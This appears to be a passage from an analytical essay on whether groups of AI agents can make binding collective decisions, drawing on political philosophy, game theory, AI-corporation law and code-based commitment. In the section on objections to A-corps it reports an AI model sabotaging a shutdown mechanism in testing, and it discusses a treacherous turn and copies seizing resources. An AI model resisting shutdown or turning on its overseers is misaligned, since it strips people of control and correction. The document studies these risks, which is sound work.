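Replacing majority voting with another rule of the same general kind would not solve the problem. Pettit refers to a theorem that he and List published in 2002, which covers any group of two or more members facing linked questions like these. It says that no rule can meet all of the following requirements:

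- The rule works for every combination of votes that members could consistently cast.
- It gives each member's vote the same weight.
- It treats every statement in the same way, including denials, and decides each one only by the votes on that statement.
- It gives the group an answer to every question, and the answers never contradict one another.

The proof for the three agents has two cases. If two votes are enough for the group to accept a statement, the group accepts *p*, *q* and "no cap", which contradict one another. If two votes are not enough, the group can accept neither *p* nor "no cap", so it has to accept "not *p*" and "cap", which have one supporter each. These answers are also contradictory, because the agents had agreed to adopt a cap only if *p* is true.

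A group that wants consistent views must therefore give up at least one requirement. It could let one agent decide everything, which abandons equal weight. It could require unanimity, but then the three agents would settle none of their questions. Or it could vote only on the premises, *p* and *q*, and work out what follows. The group would then adopt the cap even though two of the three agents reject it.

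List notes that in extreme cases a group may hold a view that no member shares. The example can produce such a case if the agents add a third condition for adopting a cap, that they can check one another's use of computing time. If each agent rejects a different condition, every condition still passes by 2–1, and the group adopts a cap that all three members think it should not adopt.

This is probably the best reason for saying that a group can have a mind of its own. It also matters in practice, because a new instance that polled its colleagues might find that they all oppose the cap and wrongly conclude that the group never adopted one.

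However, members can manipulate a decision made from premises. Agent B opposes the cap and can defeat it by voting "no" on *p*, even though it believes that time is scarce. Whoever chooses the premises also has some influence over the result. So the group's view may be consistent and still reflect what one member wanted.

Pettit suggests a more flexible remedy, which he calls a straw-vote procedure. The group votes on each question in turn and checks the result against its earlier votes. If it finds a contradiction, the members discuss which vote to give up. In the example they could drop *p*, drop *q* or accept the cap, and the ballots don't determine which. If nobody will change position, the group fails as an agent and may have to dissolve.

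The members can also give this job to a committee. With AI agents, it would be easy to give it to a single coordinating agent. But Pettit points out that if one person decides everything, it might be better to describe that person as an individual agent with helpers. The same could be true of a system in which one AI agent directs all the others.

### Pettit's five elements

Consistent voting is only part of what Pettit thinks a group agent needs. He distinguishes five elements:

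1. The group pursues its goals flexibly as circumstances change.
2. Members acquiesce in what the group requires of them and of one another.
3. They authorise a voice that settles what the group thinks and wants.
4. Unless a single spokesperson provides that voice, they construct one, for instance by voting and then repairing any contradictions.
5. The group can make commitments and honour them.

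He thinks a group could become an agent with the first four alone, but that the ability to commit inevitably comes with them.

Flexibility separates a group agent from people who merely act together. Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but nothing determines what the group would have done if there had been a life raft, or if they had been hiking and the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. They have a plan for this rescue but no procedure for making other plans. A club or company has such a procedure, and Pettit says its way of revising its attitudes must be able to survive changes of personnel.

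The five computing agents resemble the strangers on the beach if they only ever voted once. If they had a standing procedure for new circumstances, it would determine what the group would do about the 35-unit job, regardless of which instances were running that day.

The idea of a voice comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Pettit stresses that an authorised spokesperson's words settle what the group thinks, rather than report what it already thinks, because members have undertaken to act on them. This offers an answer to one objection to Bratman's account of institutions, that it leaves unclear what evidence an institution has. If one computing agent discovers that demand has fallen, the group comes to believe it when its procedure adopts the finding or when the finding follows obviously from what the group has already accepted, not merely because a member believes it.

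### Whether AI agents acquiesce

Pettit wrote about people, so one can only infer what he would require of AI agents. His idea of acquiescence is undemanding. Members must go along with the group intentionally, but they need not want it to succeed. They can contribute half-heartedly, just as someone climbing dangerous mountains may knowingly risk their health while regretting the risk. Members need not have much choice either. A worker who takes a job to avoid starvation still acquiesces. So does someone who follows instructions for a wage, provided they foresee that this will contribute to what the group does.

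An AI agent's inability to refuse would therefore not disqualify it. It matters more whether the agent has any idea that it is contributing to a group. An instance might read the voting rule, the cap and a list of the other agents' jobs, and then stop at 20 units because the cap applies to it. It would at least be behaving as an acquiescing member would. Another instance might be told only to summarise a file using few resources. It may also use fewer than 20 units, but it cannot foresee that this helps a group keep its decision. Many systems divide work among agents this way, so a group could easily contain some agents that acquiesce and others that don't.

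A sceptic could say that even the well-informed instance merely produces the text its training makes likely. Pettit contrasts human members with ants and bees, which contribute to their colonies more or less mechanically. People think of what they do for a group as their own action, for which others may hold them responsible. AI agents fit neither description very well. They can weigh an instruction against other considerations and do not always follow it, but it is unclear whether they regard anything as an action they must answer for.

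If AI agents do not acquiesce, a group of them could still be an agent of some kind, because Pettit accepts that an ant colony pursues goals as a single animal does. But the group would have more trouble with commitment. According to Pettit, the voice that speaks for a human group has authority because the members have undertaken to follow it, which ants have not done. A builder could make every instance treat a recorded decision as final, but then the group would keep to its decisions because the builder programmed it to, not because its members had accepted anything.

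### How a group can commit itself

Pettit explains commitment in terms of the excuses a speaker gives up. Suppose someone tells an operator, "The group intends to keep each agent to 20 units this week", and the group then fails to do so. If the statement was just a report, the speaker can say either that they were wrong about what the group intended or that the group has since changed its mind. A speaker who *avows* an intention gives up the first excuse, and one who *pledges* it gives up both.

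A group avows its intentions almost automatically, because its authorised voice settles them and so can't be mistaken about them. To pledge an intention, the group also needs a reason to stick to it when it would otherwise reconsider. Pettit thinks the benefits of being trusted can provide that reason. A group can pledge only its intentions, not its beliefs, because its beliefs have to follow the evidence.

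This is commitment in the game theorist's sense of staking something on one's words. Pettit says that it differs from the normative kind of commitment that Gilbert and Bratman disagree about. His account is therefore easier to satisfy in one respect, because nobody has to show that the members owe each other anything. But the group must have something to lose. A company that breaks its word may lose customers the following year, but a group of AI agents that an operator assembles for one afternoon has no future business to lose. If the same agents can come back under a new name, they also lose little by breaking a promise. Pettit's account seems to suit long-running groups much better, particularly if outsiders can recognise them and look up what they did before.

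This view also explains less than Gilbert's about what an individual member owes the others. Pettit writes that an authorised voice binds members as long as they do not choose to leave the group or start a revolt within it. The instance with the 35-unit job might claim that it is leaving. The other agents could perhaps exclude it from the shared computing time, but it hasn't obviously wronged them. So the group may have committed itself to the cap, for example in a promise to its operator, without that commitment settling what each instance owes the others.

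### A causal test of collective agency

Builders applying these ideas would need a way to tell whether a group has become an agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test based on prediction. The aim is to detect cases where several simple AI systems inadvertently form a larger agent with goals that none of them has.

The test compares two models of the same group. The detailed model includes every member, with its own choices and aims. The simple model replaces them with a single actor that pursues a single goal. The group counts as one agent if both models predict the same behaviour, both when nobody interferes and when somebody changes the circumstances. Formally, let *y* be a change to the detailed model, ω(*y*) the corresponding change to the simple model, and τ a function that translates the detailed model's outcomes into the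 simple model's. The simple model passes if its outcomes after ω(*y*) have the same probabilities as the detailed model's outcomes after *y*, translated by τ, for every *y* that has a corresponding change in the simple model.

The changes matter because many models could fit what a group has done so far. A group pursuing a goal should also adjust its behaviour when something else begins to serve that goal better.

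The main illustration is the actor-critic system, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor aims for a high prediction and the critic aims for an accurate one, so neither aims for the reward itself. Together, though, they can choose the action with the higher expected reward. Suppose that action 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.7, while action 0 does so with probability 0.2. State 1 gives a reward with probability 0.9, and the only other state does so with probability 0.1. An accurate critic predicts 0.66 for action 1 and 0.26 for action 0, so the actor chooses action 1. If the two states swap reward probabilities, the accurate predictions become 0.34 and 0.74, and the actor switches to action 0.

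A single agent that wanted the reward would make both of these choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match always holds in their one-step version of the system, so the actor and critic together count as one agent that pursues the reward. This solves a puzzle from earlier work, which analysed the parts separately and suggested that neither had an incentive to influence the state, although the whole system plainly did. The example also suggests that the question of what counts as one agent applies within each member of a group. Arbel and colleagues observe that even a "single" AI agent is often an ensemble of instances based on several models.

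Agents can share a goal and still fail the test. In another example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 2 if both choose 1, receives 1 if both choose 0, and receives nothing otherwise. A single agent in control of both choices would always pick 1 for both. Two separate agents can end up at 0 and 0, since neither gains by switching alone, so the simple model makes the wrong prediction. The pair passes if each agent assumes, when choosing, that the other will adapt to its choice. Whether AI agents with the same goal form a collective agent may therefore depend on how they reason about one another.

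Jørgensen and colleagues then examine how far different voting rules turn the voters into a single agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's payoff is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen. The simulation lowered *a* by different amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and recalculated the results of the votes. A neural network learned from 1,000 such changes how to treat each country as one agent with a payoff of the same form. The researchers then tested its predictions on 500 new changes, using as a baseline the prediction that pollution would stay as it was.

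| How each country decides | Error when treating countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves: citizens report their payoffs, payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country picks the level with the highest total payoff | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator: one citizen, drawn by lot, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

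The first result is the least surprising, because payoffs of this form add up to a total of the same form. In theory the countries therefore match the one-agent model exactly, and the remaining error comes from the learning process. The result for median voting is more informative, because the median vote of 99 to 412 citizens might not have behaved like the choice of one agent. Under random dictatorship, the outcome depends heavily on who is drawn, and the model did worse than assuming no change. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and deliberately kept it simple.

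These results do not show which voting rules bind. An agreement to draw lots could bind the five computing agents as firmly as a median vote would, even if their group then failed the test. In the simulation, each country pollutes at exactly the level the vote produces, and no citizen can defy the result. Decisions hold there by assumption, but why they should hold is an open question in the example of the 35-unit job.

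Binding and agency also differ in the case of a strict physical limit. Jørgensen and colleagues prove, under certain technical conditions, that a group is not an agent in any interesting sense if none of its members ever changes its behaviour in response to circumstances. Five programs that always use exactly 20 units would be such a group. The limit would constrain them completely, but they would not form a group agent.

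Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that goal-directed behaviour may not be all there is to agency. List similarly thinks that successfully interpreting something as an agent is good evidence that it is one, but that being an agent consists in meeting his three conditions.

### Coordination among language models

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for signs of group-level organisation in actual language models, whereas the simulated voters were equations. In each round of a guessing game, ten GPT-4.1 agents each named a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate or see one another's guesses, and they did not know the size of the group. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all the agents react to "too high" in the same way, the total tends to swing back and forth, so it helps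 if they respond differently from one another.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. One prompt gave only the rules, another also gave each agent a persona, and the last added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. One of the measures was

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

where *V*ₜ is the group's error in round *t*, *X*ₖ,ₜ is agent *k*'s guess, and *I* is mutual information, or how much one quantity tells you about another. If *S* is positive, the group's current error says more about its next error than the individual guesses do when you take them one by one and add up what they tell you.

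The evidence that groups had this property is real but somewhat weak. Only about 3.5% of the groups passed the test individually at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance, but tests that combined all the groups gave highly significant results for every prompt. The prompts differed more clearly on another measure, which tracked how well the guesses of three agents jointly predicted the group's next error. It was around zero with the first two prompts and clearly positive when agents had to think about the others. Agents with personas also settled into more distinct roles, and even more so with the added instruction.

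Yet the three kinds of group did not differ significantly in how often they found the target. Neither the measure of how much the agents' guesses revealed only in combination nor the measure of how much they overlapped predicted success by itself, but groups did better when they scored high on both. This fits the common-sense idea that team members should work towards the same thing in different ways, though the evidence comes from one game and fairly old models.

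Riedl found that a sentence or two in a prompt can change how a group of language models coordinates, which is the most useful finding for the view that organisation makes a group an agent. But the agents settled into their roles without deciding anything as a group. Riedl also warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from the results, because much simpler systems can show the same kind of structure.

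### Doubts about whether groups are agents

Some philosophers deny that even well-organised human groups are agents. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, argues that there are only individuals who synchronise their intentions. Spiegel relies on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of human evolution, in which our ancestors first learned to pursue a common goal with a partner, such as hunting an antelope, and later to follow conventions shared with strangers. For Spiegel, a norm is the result of combining individuals' intentions by some rule of aggregation. On this view, people who call Russia an aggressor are referring to many individuals waging a war together, and there is no further agent called "Russia".

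The discursive dilemma does not refute this position. List and Pettit agree that a group's attitudes depend on those of its members. They prove only that this dependence can't work separately for each question if the group is to be consistent. A sceptic can accept this and still hold that nothing exists beyond the three agents and their voting procedure. To answer the sceptic, List needs his other argument, that social science can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents. To rebut that argument, Spiegel would have to show that social science can explain their behaviour without treating them this way.

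The sceptical account is not straightforward to apply to AI agents either. Tomasello describes abilities that evolved in humans, and Spiegel thinks the individuals in a group must at least all want to be members. AI agents usually belong to a group because somebody assigned them to it. A sceptic might conclude that they cannot even synchronise in the relevant sense, or accept that some other mechanism has the same effect.

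Even if groups are not agents, their decisions could still create duties, but only for individuals. Each of the five computing agents could have a duty to respect the cap, for example, but the existence of a group that outlives them could no longer explain that duty.

### Obligations without a group agent

Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, accepts that some groups are agents and concludes that other groups can have abilities but, at least if they are large, no obligations. Humanity as a whole can make the planet uninhabitable, and a mob can storm the Capitol, even though no member could do either alone. Saying that the group has the ability helps explain how such things happen. Obligations, however, are meant to guide action. There is no point in demanding something from a group that can't decide whether to comply, so a group that can't make decisions can't have obligations.

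The argument needs the premise that groups of this kind never make decisions. Collins defends it by examining the most promising counterexamples. Every human being might decide to help stop climate change, but that would be billions of individual decisions with the same content. People on an internet forum might argue until they all agree, but each would still have the final say over their own decision. Exchanges of the form "I will if you will", which Velleman thought could create a shared intention, do not produce a group decision either. If a driver decides to turn left if the car in front does, the two drivers have not made a decision together. Velleman's further conditions, that the statements be public and that one answer the other, rule out this case, but Collins doubts that even an exchange that meets them amounts to a decision by the group.

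On this view, a group becomes an agent when there is a commitment to making its beliefs, preferences and other attitudes a consistent whole, or achieving "overall rational unity". The group need not have achieved this unity yet. A rule that a majority vote settles a matter for the group already implies such a commitment.

Collins's examples are large groups of people, but the distinction seems to carry over to the smaller groups of AI agents. If the five computing agents each resolve to use no more than 20 units, they have made five decisions. As a group, they can stay within their 100 units but perhaps have no obligation to. If they adopt a majority rule and vote, the group may have made a decision. The three agents whose votes contradicted one another could still form a group agent if they are committed to resolving the contradiction. If they leave it in the record and each follow whichever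 vote they prefer, they probably do not form one.

Some philosophers think that the members of a group can hold an obligation jointly even if the group is not an agent. Collins rejects this for groups as large as humanity. Joint obligation is more plausible for five agents that can all read the same record, but we would still have to explain how the obligation passes to the instances that replace them overnight, which is the problem that the appeal to group agency was supposed to avoid.

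## The view that law or code does the binding

Tenants have to follow a lease even if they would now prefer not to, partly because a court will enforce it. The day-two instances may be in a similar position. If a court or a computer program can keep the 20-unit cap in place, it may not matter whether an AI agent can commit itself or whether the five agents together form a larger agent.

### Hobbes on covenants and artificial persons

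Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version of this view in *Leviathan* (1651), where he writes that covenants "without the sword, are but words". Without a government, he thinks, an agreement that neither side has carried out yet becomes void as soon as either has good reason to suspect the other, because whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow. A power strong enough to compel both sides removes that suspicion.

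Hobbes's account depends both on force and on people authorising somebody to use it. He compares authorisation to the theatre, where an actor speaks words that belong to an author, and the author is responsible for them. Hobbes calls someone who speaks for others in this way an artificial person, and he says a crowd becomes one person when every member has authorised the same representative. If the representative is an assembly, the majority's voice counts as the voice of all. People who voted against the result are bound too, because by joining the assembly they tacitly agreed to accept what the majority decided.

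Hobbes also saw that a government would collapse every generation if it ended when its founders died, so he wanted rules of succession to give it an "artificial eternity of life". The five computing agents would need similar rules every night.

It is unclear whether Hobbes would let AI agents authorise anything. He says people can't make covenants with animals, because animals don't understand speech and so can't accept a transfer of rights. That reason doesn't obviously exclude a language model, which can at least answer an offer. But he also says children and people without the use of reason can't be authors, although a guardian can represent them. Even a bridge can have a representative if its owner appoints one. On his theory, the agents might authorise the voting procedure themselves, if they have enough reason to count as authors. Or their principals might authorise it for them, as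 the owner does for the bridge. The second way requires nothing of the agents, but Hobbes thinks it works only where a government already exists.

### Searle on statuses

John Searle's theory of institutions explains what a community can add to a physical barrier. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he imagines a tribe that builds a wall around its territory. At first the wall keeps people out because it is hard to climb. It later decays into a line of stones, but everyone still treats the line as the boundary. The stones couldn't stop anyone, and they mark the boundary only because people recognise them as having that status.

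Searle calls this a status function, with the general form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a piece of paper counts as money, and a signature counts as acceptance of a contract. Such statuses carry rights and duties, which give people reasons to act that don't depend on what they want at the time. People can recognise a status without approving of it, and many do so grudgingly.

A program that blocks the 21st unit works like Searle's wall. The cap would be more like the line of stones if people recognised a majority vote of the agents as settling how much computing time each may use. Searle was writing about human communities, but one can infer that the principals and the operator could give the vote this status without the agents' help, as a legislature can give companies legal status.

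However, a line of stones keeps people out only if those who might cross it recognise it. If the humans recognise the cap but the instance with the 35-unit job does not, the humans have grounds to penalise the instance for overuse. The instance may still have no reason to stop at 20, though a penalty could give it one.

### What a penalty assumes

Suppose that two agents agree to share a resource. Each gets 3 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that agent gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each agent does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, although both would rather have 3 than 1. Now add a penalty *F* that an agent pays for breaking the agreement, if somebody detects it, which happens with probability *p*. The agent's average payoffs are:

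| | The other agent keeps the agreement | The other agent breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agreement | 3 | 0 |
| Break the agreement | 5 − *pF* | 1 − *pF* |

An agent gains 5 − 3 = 2 by breaking an agreement that the other side keeps, and 1 by breaking one that the other side also breaks. Keeping the agreement is therefore the best choice in both cases if the expected penalty, *pF*, is greater than 2. This requires *F* to be more than 4 if half of all breaches are detected, and more than 20 if only one in ten is.

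This assumes that the agent minds the loss and that the penalty reaches the right agent. Let *w* be the weight that the agent gives to losing *F*, compared with its weight of 1 on the gains, and let *r* be the chance that a penalty for a detected breach falls on the agent responsible. If the agent doesn't care about penalties that fall elsewhere, the condition becomes

*wrpF* > 2

With *w* = 1 and both probabilities at one half, *F* must be more than 8. If an instance cares only about today's job and the penalty comes tomorrow, *w* is zero and no penalty is large enough. A penalty also cannot take more than the agent has. An agent with assets of 15 can lose only 15 to a penalty of 20, so at a detection rate of one in ten it would still gain by breaking the agreement.

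Hobbes discussed a "Fool" who thinks it reasonable to break covenants whenever breaking them benefits him. Hobbes answered, in part, that nobody would knowingly accept such a person as an ally. This answer also depends on others being able to recognise who broke the covenant, which is often difficult with AI agents.

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter her. But if the twins are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes, and deterrence requires punishing both. So the law has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, depending on how their goals are related.

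### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues call connecting an AI system's actions to a human principal *thin* identification. It resembles the rules that require banks to identify their customers. *Thick* identification means sorting AI systems into lasting agents with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on an agent whose behaviour it can change.

Thin identification isn't enough, because holding the humans liable doesn't always work. A user can't check every decision an agent makes without losing most of the benefit of having one. Arbel and colleagues compare this with a Walmart employee who commits a murder. If better hiring or supervision could have prevented it, Walmart should pay. But often only the employee knew of the plan, and the employee could have prevented the crime by not committing it.

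Their solution to both problems is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to register their names publicly, which would solve the problem of thin identity. By default they would risk only what they had invested, although courts could hold them personally liable in cases such as fraud or underfunding the company.

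In an ordinary company, one can find out what the company has done by asking whom the shareholders elected and whom the directors hired. This is no help if nobody can tell the AI agents apart, so an A-corp would act through digital certificates:

1. When the company is formed, one or more AI agents receive a secret cryptographic key that carries full powers.
2. The keyholder issues tokens with narrower powers. One instance might be able to inspect network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100.
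3. A bank or supplier checks the credentials against a public registry. A transaction outside a token's limits fails, much as a card payment does when it exceeds the credit limit.
4. Whatever an agent does with valid credentials is the company's act. The company can't object that the agent went beyond its role, as an employer sometimes can.

The bank therefore doesn't need to know whether it is dealing with the same AI agent as yesterday. Anyone investigating a harmful act could trace the token back to the key, the company and its human owners.

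Thick identity is harder, and the proposal relies on an argument about resources. An AI agent needs computing power to run, and it will need things like money whatever its goal is. If the A-corp owns these resources, a court that takes them away sets back the goals of the agents that control the company. For this to work, an agent only has to act in ways that tend to bring about its goals and register that losing resources makes this harder. Arbel and colleagues stress that it doesn't have to fear a penalty or want anything in the way that people do.

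They expect incentives to limit how a keyholder shares its powers. A keyholder that hands full powers to an agent with other goals could lose everything the company owns, so it should give them only to agents it is confident have the same goals. In one of their examples, the keyholder has to book a flight to Istanbul, and another copy of the same model has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. The keyholder might let the other copy research car services to the airport, and give it wider powers later if it proves reliable.

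An exact copy of an agent could still be its rival. If the agent's goal is for users to get help, it can trust the copy with the company's money. But if its goal is to be the only agent that helps them, the copy will have the same goal for itself and try to take over the resources.

Some keyholders will misjudge whom to trust. Selection is supposed to correct for these mistakes, because a company whose agents work against each other will use up its money, lose access to computing power and disappear. The companies that survive should be those that pursue coherent goals, without any official having to work out what those goals are or how many AI agents each company contains.

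### What this would do for the cap

Suppose each of the five computing agents runs its own A-corp, and the companies sign a contract capping each at 20 units. The companies would survive the overnight restart, so the contract would too. A court could award damages against the company whose instance used 35 units, without asking whether that instance remembered the vote or was the same agent that voted. This is the clearest answer so far to what could make the cap binding on day two.

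The answer changes if all five agents work inside one A-corp. Their vote then has no legal effect until an agent with the right credentials acts on it, and the law doesn't recognise any of the five separately. Arbel and colleagues say that a keyholder that grants an agent broad powers has no legal remedy if the agent misuses them. Presumably an ordinary member cheated of its computing time would have no remedy either. The other agents could respond only through the key, for instance by cancelling a token.

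Arbel and colleagues describe 17 instances that decide collectively how to use their A-corp's assets, but they don't give a voting rule or explain what holds a dissenting instance to the result. So the A-corp seems much better at binding a group to outsiders than at binding its members to one another.

### Testing the proposal against its objections

Arbel and colleagues answer three objections, including that they treat AI agents too much like people. They reply that they are predicting behaviour and make no claims about feelings. This seems fair, but it makes their proposal depend on how agents respond to losses, and the evidence they cite suggests that those responses can depend a good deal on wording. In 2025, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. It resisted less when told to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself",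 to be shut down. Models that already resisted did so more when told that no other copy of them existed.

Arbel and colleagues conclude that at least some models extend concern for themselves to their copies. Their results could also mean that the weight *w* in the penalty calculation is not a fixed feature of a model. If a sentence in a prompt can change what a model treats as its own loss, it could also change whether a fine deters the model.

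Another objection is that an AI agent might behave well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave, which people in AI safety call a treacherous turn. An A-corp might give such an agent resources it could not otherwise get. Arbel and colleagues answer that the state could see and confiscate the resources, that lawful ways of getting rich make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would have an interest in defending the legal order. These answers are reasonable for moderately powerful agents, but confiscation works only while the state can still carry it out, and other A-corps may not help if their agents share the rebellious agent's goals.

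The remaining objection is that successful A-corps could leave AI systems in control of much of the economy. The reply depends on taxes, redistribution and voters keeping the power to regulate, so it mostly concerns politics rather than whether an A-corp can be bound.

Earlier in the article, Arbel and colleagues say they will address other problems, including companies with dysfunctional management, criminals that switch identities and catastrophic harms that happen only once. Their objections section does not reply to these separately, though the selection argument partly deals with bad management. In a footnote, they suggest that the costs of registering and funding each new company would discourage agents from setting up many.

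The proposal seems weakest against catastrophic harm. Selection removes companies only after they fail, which is too late if the first failure is disastrous. Fines can't take more than a company owns, and suing the owners deters only if they could have prevented the harm. Selection also favours companies that keep their resources, whether by obeying the law or by avoiding detection. Arbel and colleagues therefore don't rely on market pressure alone. They want the law eventually to require AI agents that deal with the public to act through registered A-corps, and to require businesses to check their credentials.

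### Personhood without an owner

An A-corp must have a human owner, but an AI agent might keep running after its owner dies. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner's death. They compare it to a ship. Shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind other companies, so maritime law lets a court arrest the ship and sell it to pay a claim, which doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship is conscious. A court might similarly seize an AI agent's money or "arrest" its software.

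Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers, rather than something to discover in an agent. They borrow this approach from the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on property, which showed that communities can separate rights that usually go together. For example, someone may have a right to use land but not to sell it. An AI agent could likewise be subject to penalties without having a vote. The main practical requirement is that the agent be "addressable", meaning that people can identify it, communicate with it and make it face consequences. A registered name or a cryptographic address could provide this.

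Like Searle's theory, this one makes the status depend on recognition, though Leibo and colleagues are writing about AI. They recommend dropping distinctions that make no practical difference, so they would probably see no point in asking whether an agent with such a status is *really* bound.

Arresting a ship compensates the victim and puts pressure on an owner who wants the ship back. If an AI agent has no owner, seizing its money can still compensate the victim, but it will change the agent's behaviour only if the agent itself responds to the loss. Leibo and colleagues limit their discussion to long-running agents that remember past interactions, which excludes instances that start afresh each time unless some lasting system connects them.

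### Argentina's automated companies

On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create "automated companies" run entirely by AI agents. The president, Javier Milei, defended the idea in the *Financial Times*. Days later, the historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked it, warning that legal personhood would give AI access to all of the financial, economic and political systems. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), a post by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, supports the idea but criticises the bill. Under Article 14, an automated company would have to state in its charter that it is automated and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It would be liable, with its own assets, for harm its AI agents cause. But the bill would not require a registry of digital keys or disclosure of the owners, so a victim might never find out which company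 to sue.

The bill would also replace a 1972 companies law. In June, the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, defended the bill before a committee and faced doubts about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The bill then stalled until the government revived it in a Senate committee in August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*).

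Later that month the government dropped the most radical part. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, announced that each automated company would need a responsible person. Bullrich spoke of "physical" persons, but the change El Día describes would also accept a legal person competent to control the automated systems. Either version would rule out a company with no human involvement. *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (Abel, 2026) still described the proposal as a bill on 2 October.

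The change moves Argentina closer to existing company law. Delaware, for instance, requires company directors to be natural persons. Statutes in Wyoming and Tennessee do recognise organisations whose members govern them through software, and Arbel and colleagues regard these statutes as a precedent for A-corps. But they don't establish that a vote among AI agents can bind anyone without a human or legal person behind it.

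### Commitment by readable code

Code can sometimes secure an agreement without a court. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how two players could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, if each submits a program to play for them and the programs can read each other. His program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects, which here means breaking the agreement.

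With the payoffs above, two players who both submit this program get 3 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program finds a difference and defects, so the player who switched gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Both are less than 3, so neither player can gain by switching alone. Game theorists call such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

The programs respond to the change in the same move, so this doesn't depend on anyone detecting a breach afterwards, as a fine does. It also doesn't require the programs to care about anything. But it doesn't guarantee cooperation, because if both players submit programs that always defect, neither gains by switching. The players still have to settle on the cooperative program.

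A more practical weakness is that the program would defect against a copy of itself with one extra space. Checking what the other program does would be better than checking how it is written, but no general method can do this for every program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial solution called FairBot, from a 2014 paper by Barasz and colleagues. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each one's decision depends on a proof about the other, and a result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves this apparent circularity. Let *P* be the statement that both programs cooperate.

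1. If there were a proof of *P*, each program could find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Each would then cooperate, which would make *P* true.
3. So the programs can prove the statement "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this statement can also prove *P*. Each program finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

Language models are much harder to read than these programs. Very different weights can produce the same behaviour. Lin and colleagues point out that feeding one neural network's weights into another takes too much computation to be practical and has no clear meaning. Checking whether two models match exactly would be easier, but a match would establish less than it does for Tennenholtz's program. Two instances with identical weights can still behave differently if their instructions or jobs differ, as they do in the computing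 case.

Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by having language models write ordinary programs to act for them. A model reads the other player's program, writes one in response, and revises it using the game's payoffs and tests of whether the code runs. The method solved several standard coordination games and a task in which agents gather food on a grid. However, the commitment lies in the program, not in the model that wrote it, so it gives no assurance about future behavior if the model can later replace the program.

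Schlegel and Sun (2025) also note in *Conditional Recall* that commitment through readable code becomes unreliable when somebody can change the code after others have inspected it. Secure hardware can help. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that shields a program even from the machine's operator and gives outsiders cryptographic proof of which program is running. However, researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by measuring things like the timing of its memory use.

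Schlegel and Sun use this hardware to let an AI agent commit to forgetting. A buyer may want to inspect a piece of information before paying, but has no need to pay after seeing it. An AI agent could inspect the information inside the protected environment, which would delete it if the agent decided not to buy. The agent couldn't keep the information even if it changed its mind. Losing memory makes this commitment possible, although it was the main obstacle for the computing agents.

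The five agents could use the same hardware to preserve their decision. Before voting, each could check the proof that the program allocating computing time will enforce the result for a week unless a majority votes to repeal it. The program would then limit the day-two instances to 20 units whether or not they knew about the vote. Whoever controls the power supply could still shut the program down.

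### Being prevented and being bound

Critics can object that an AI agent does not comply with a limit if a program prevents it from using more than 20 units, just as someone locked in a room does not keep a promise to stay there. If a software error let the agent use 35, it would have no reason to hold back or to give up the extra units. A penalty avoids part of this objection because it leaves the agent a choice. But H. L. A. Hart, whose idea of social rules Bratman used, thought that threats had a similar problem. If a gunman threatens you, you may be obliged to hand over your money, but you have no obligation to do so.

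Human institutions use force all the time, and this doesn't cancel the obligations they enforce. Leases are binding even though courts send bailiffs to evict tenants. Force may even be what makes an agreement reasonable to rely on, as Hobbes thought. But the bailiff enforces a duty that the lease had already created. Blocking the day-two instance doesn't create a duty for it if nothing else did.

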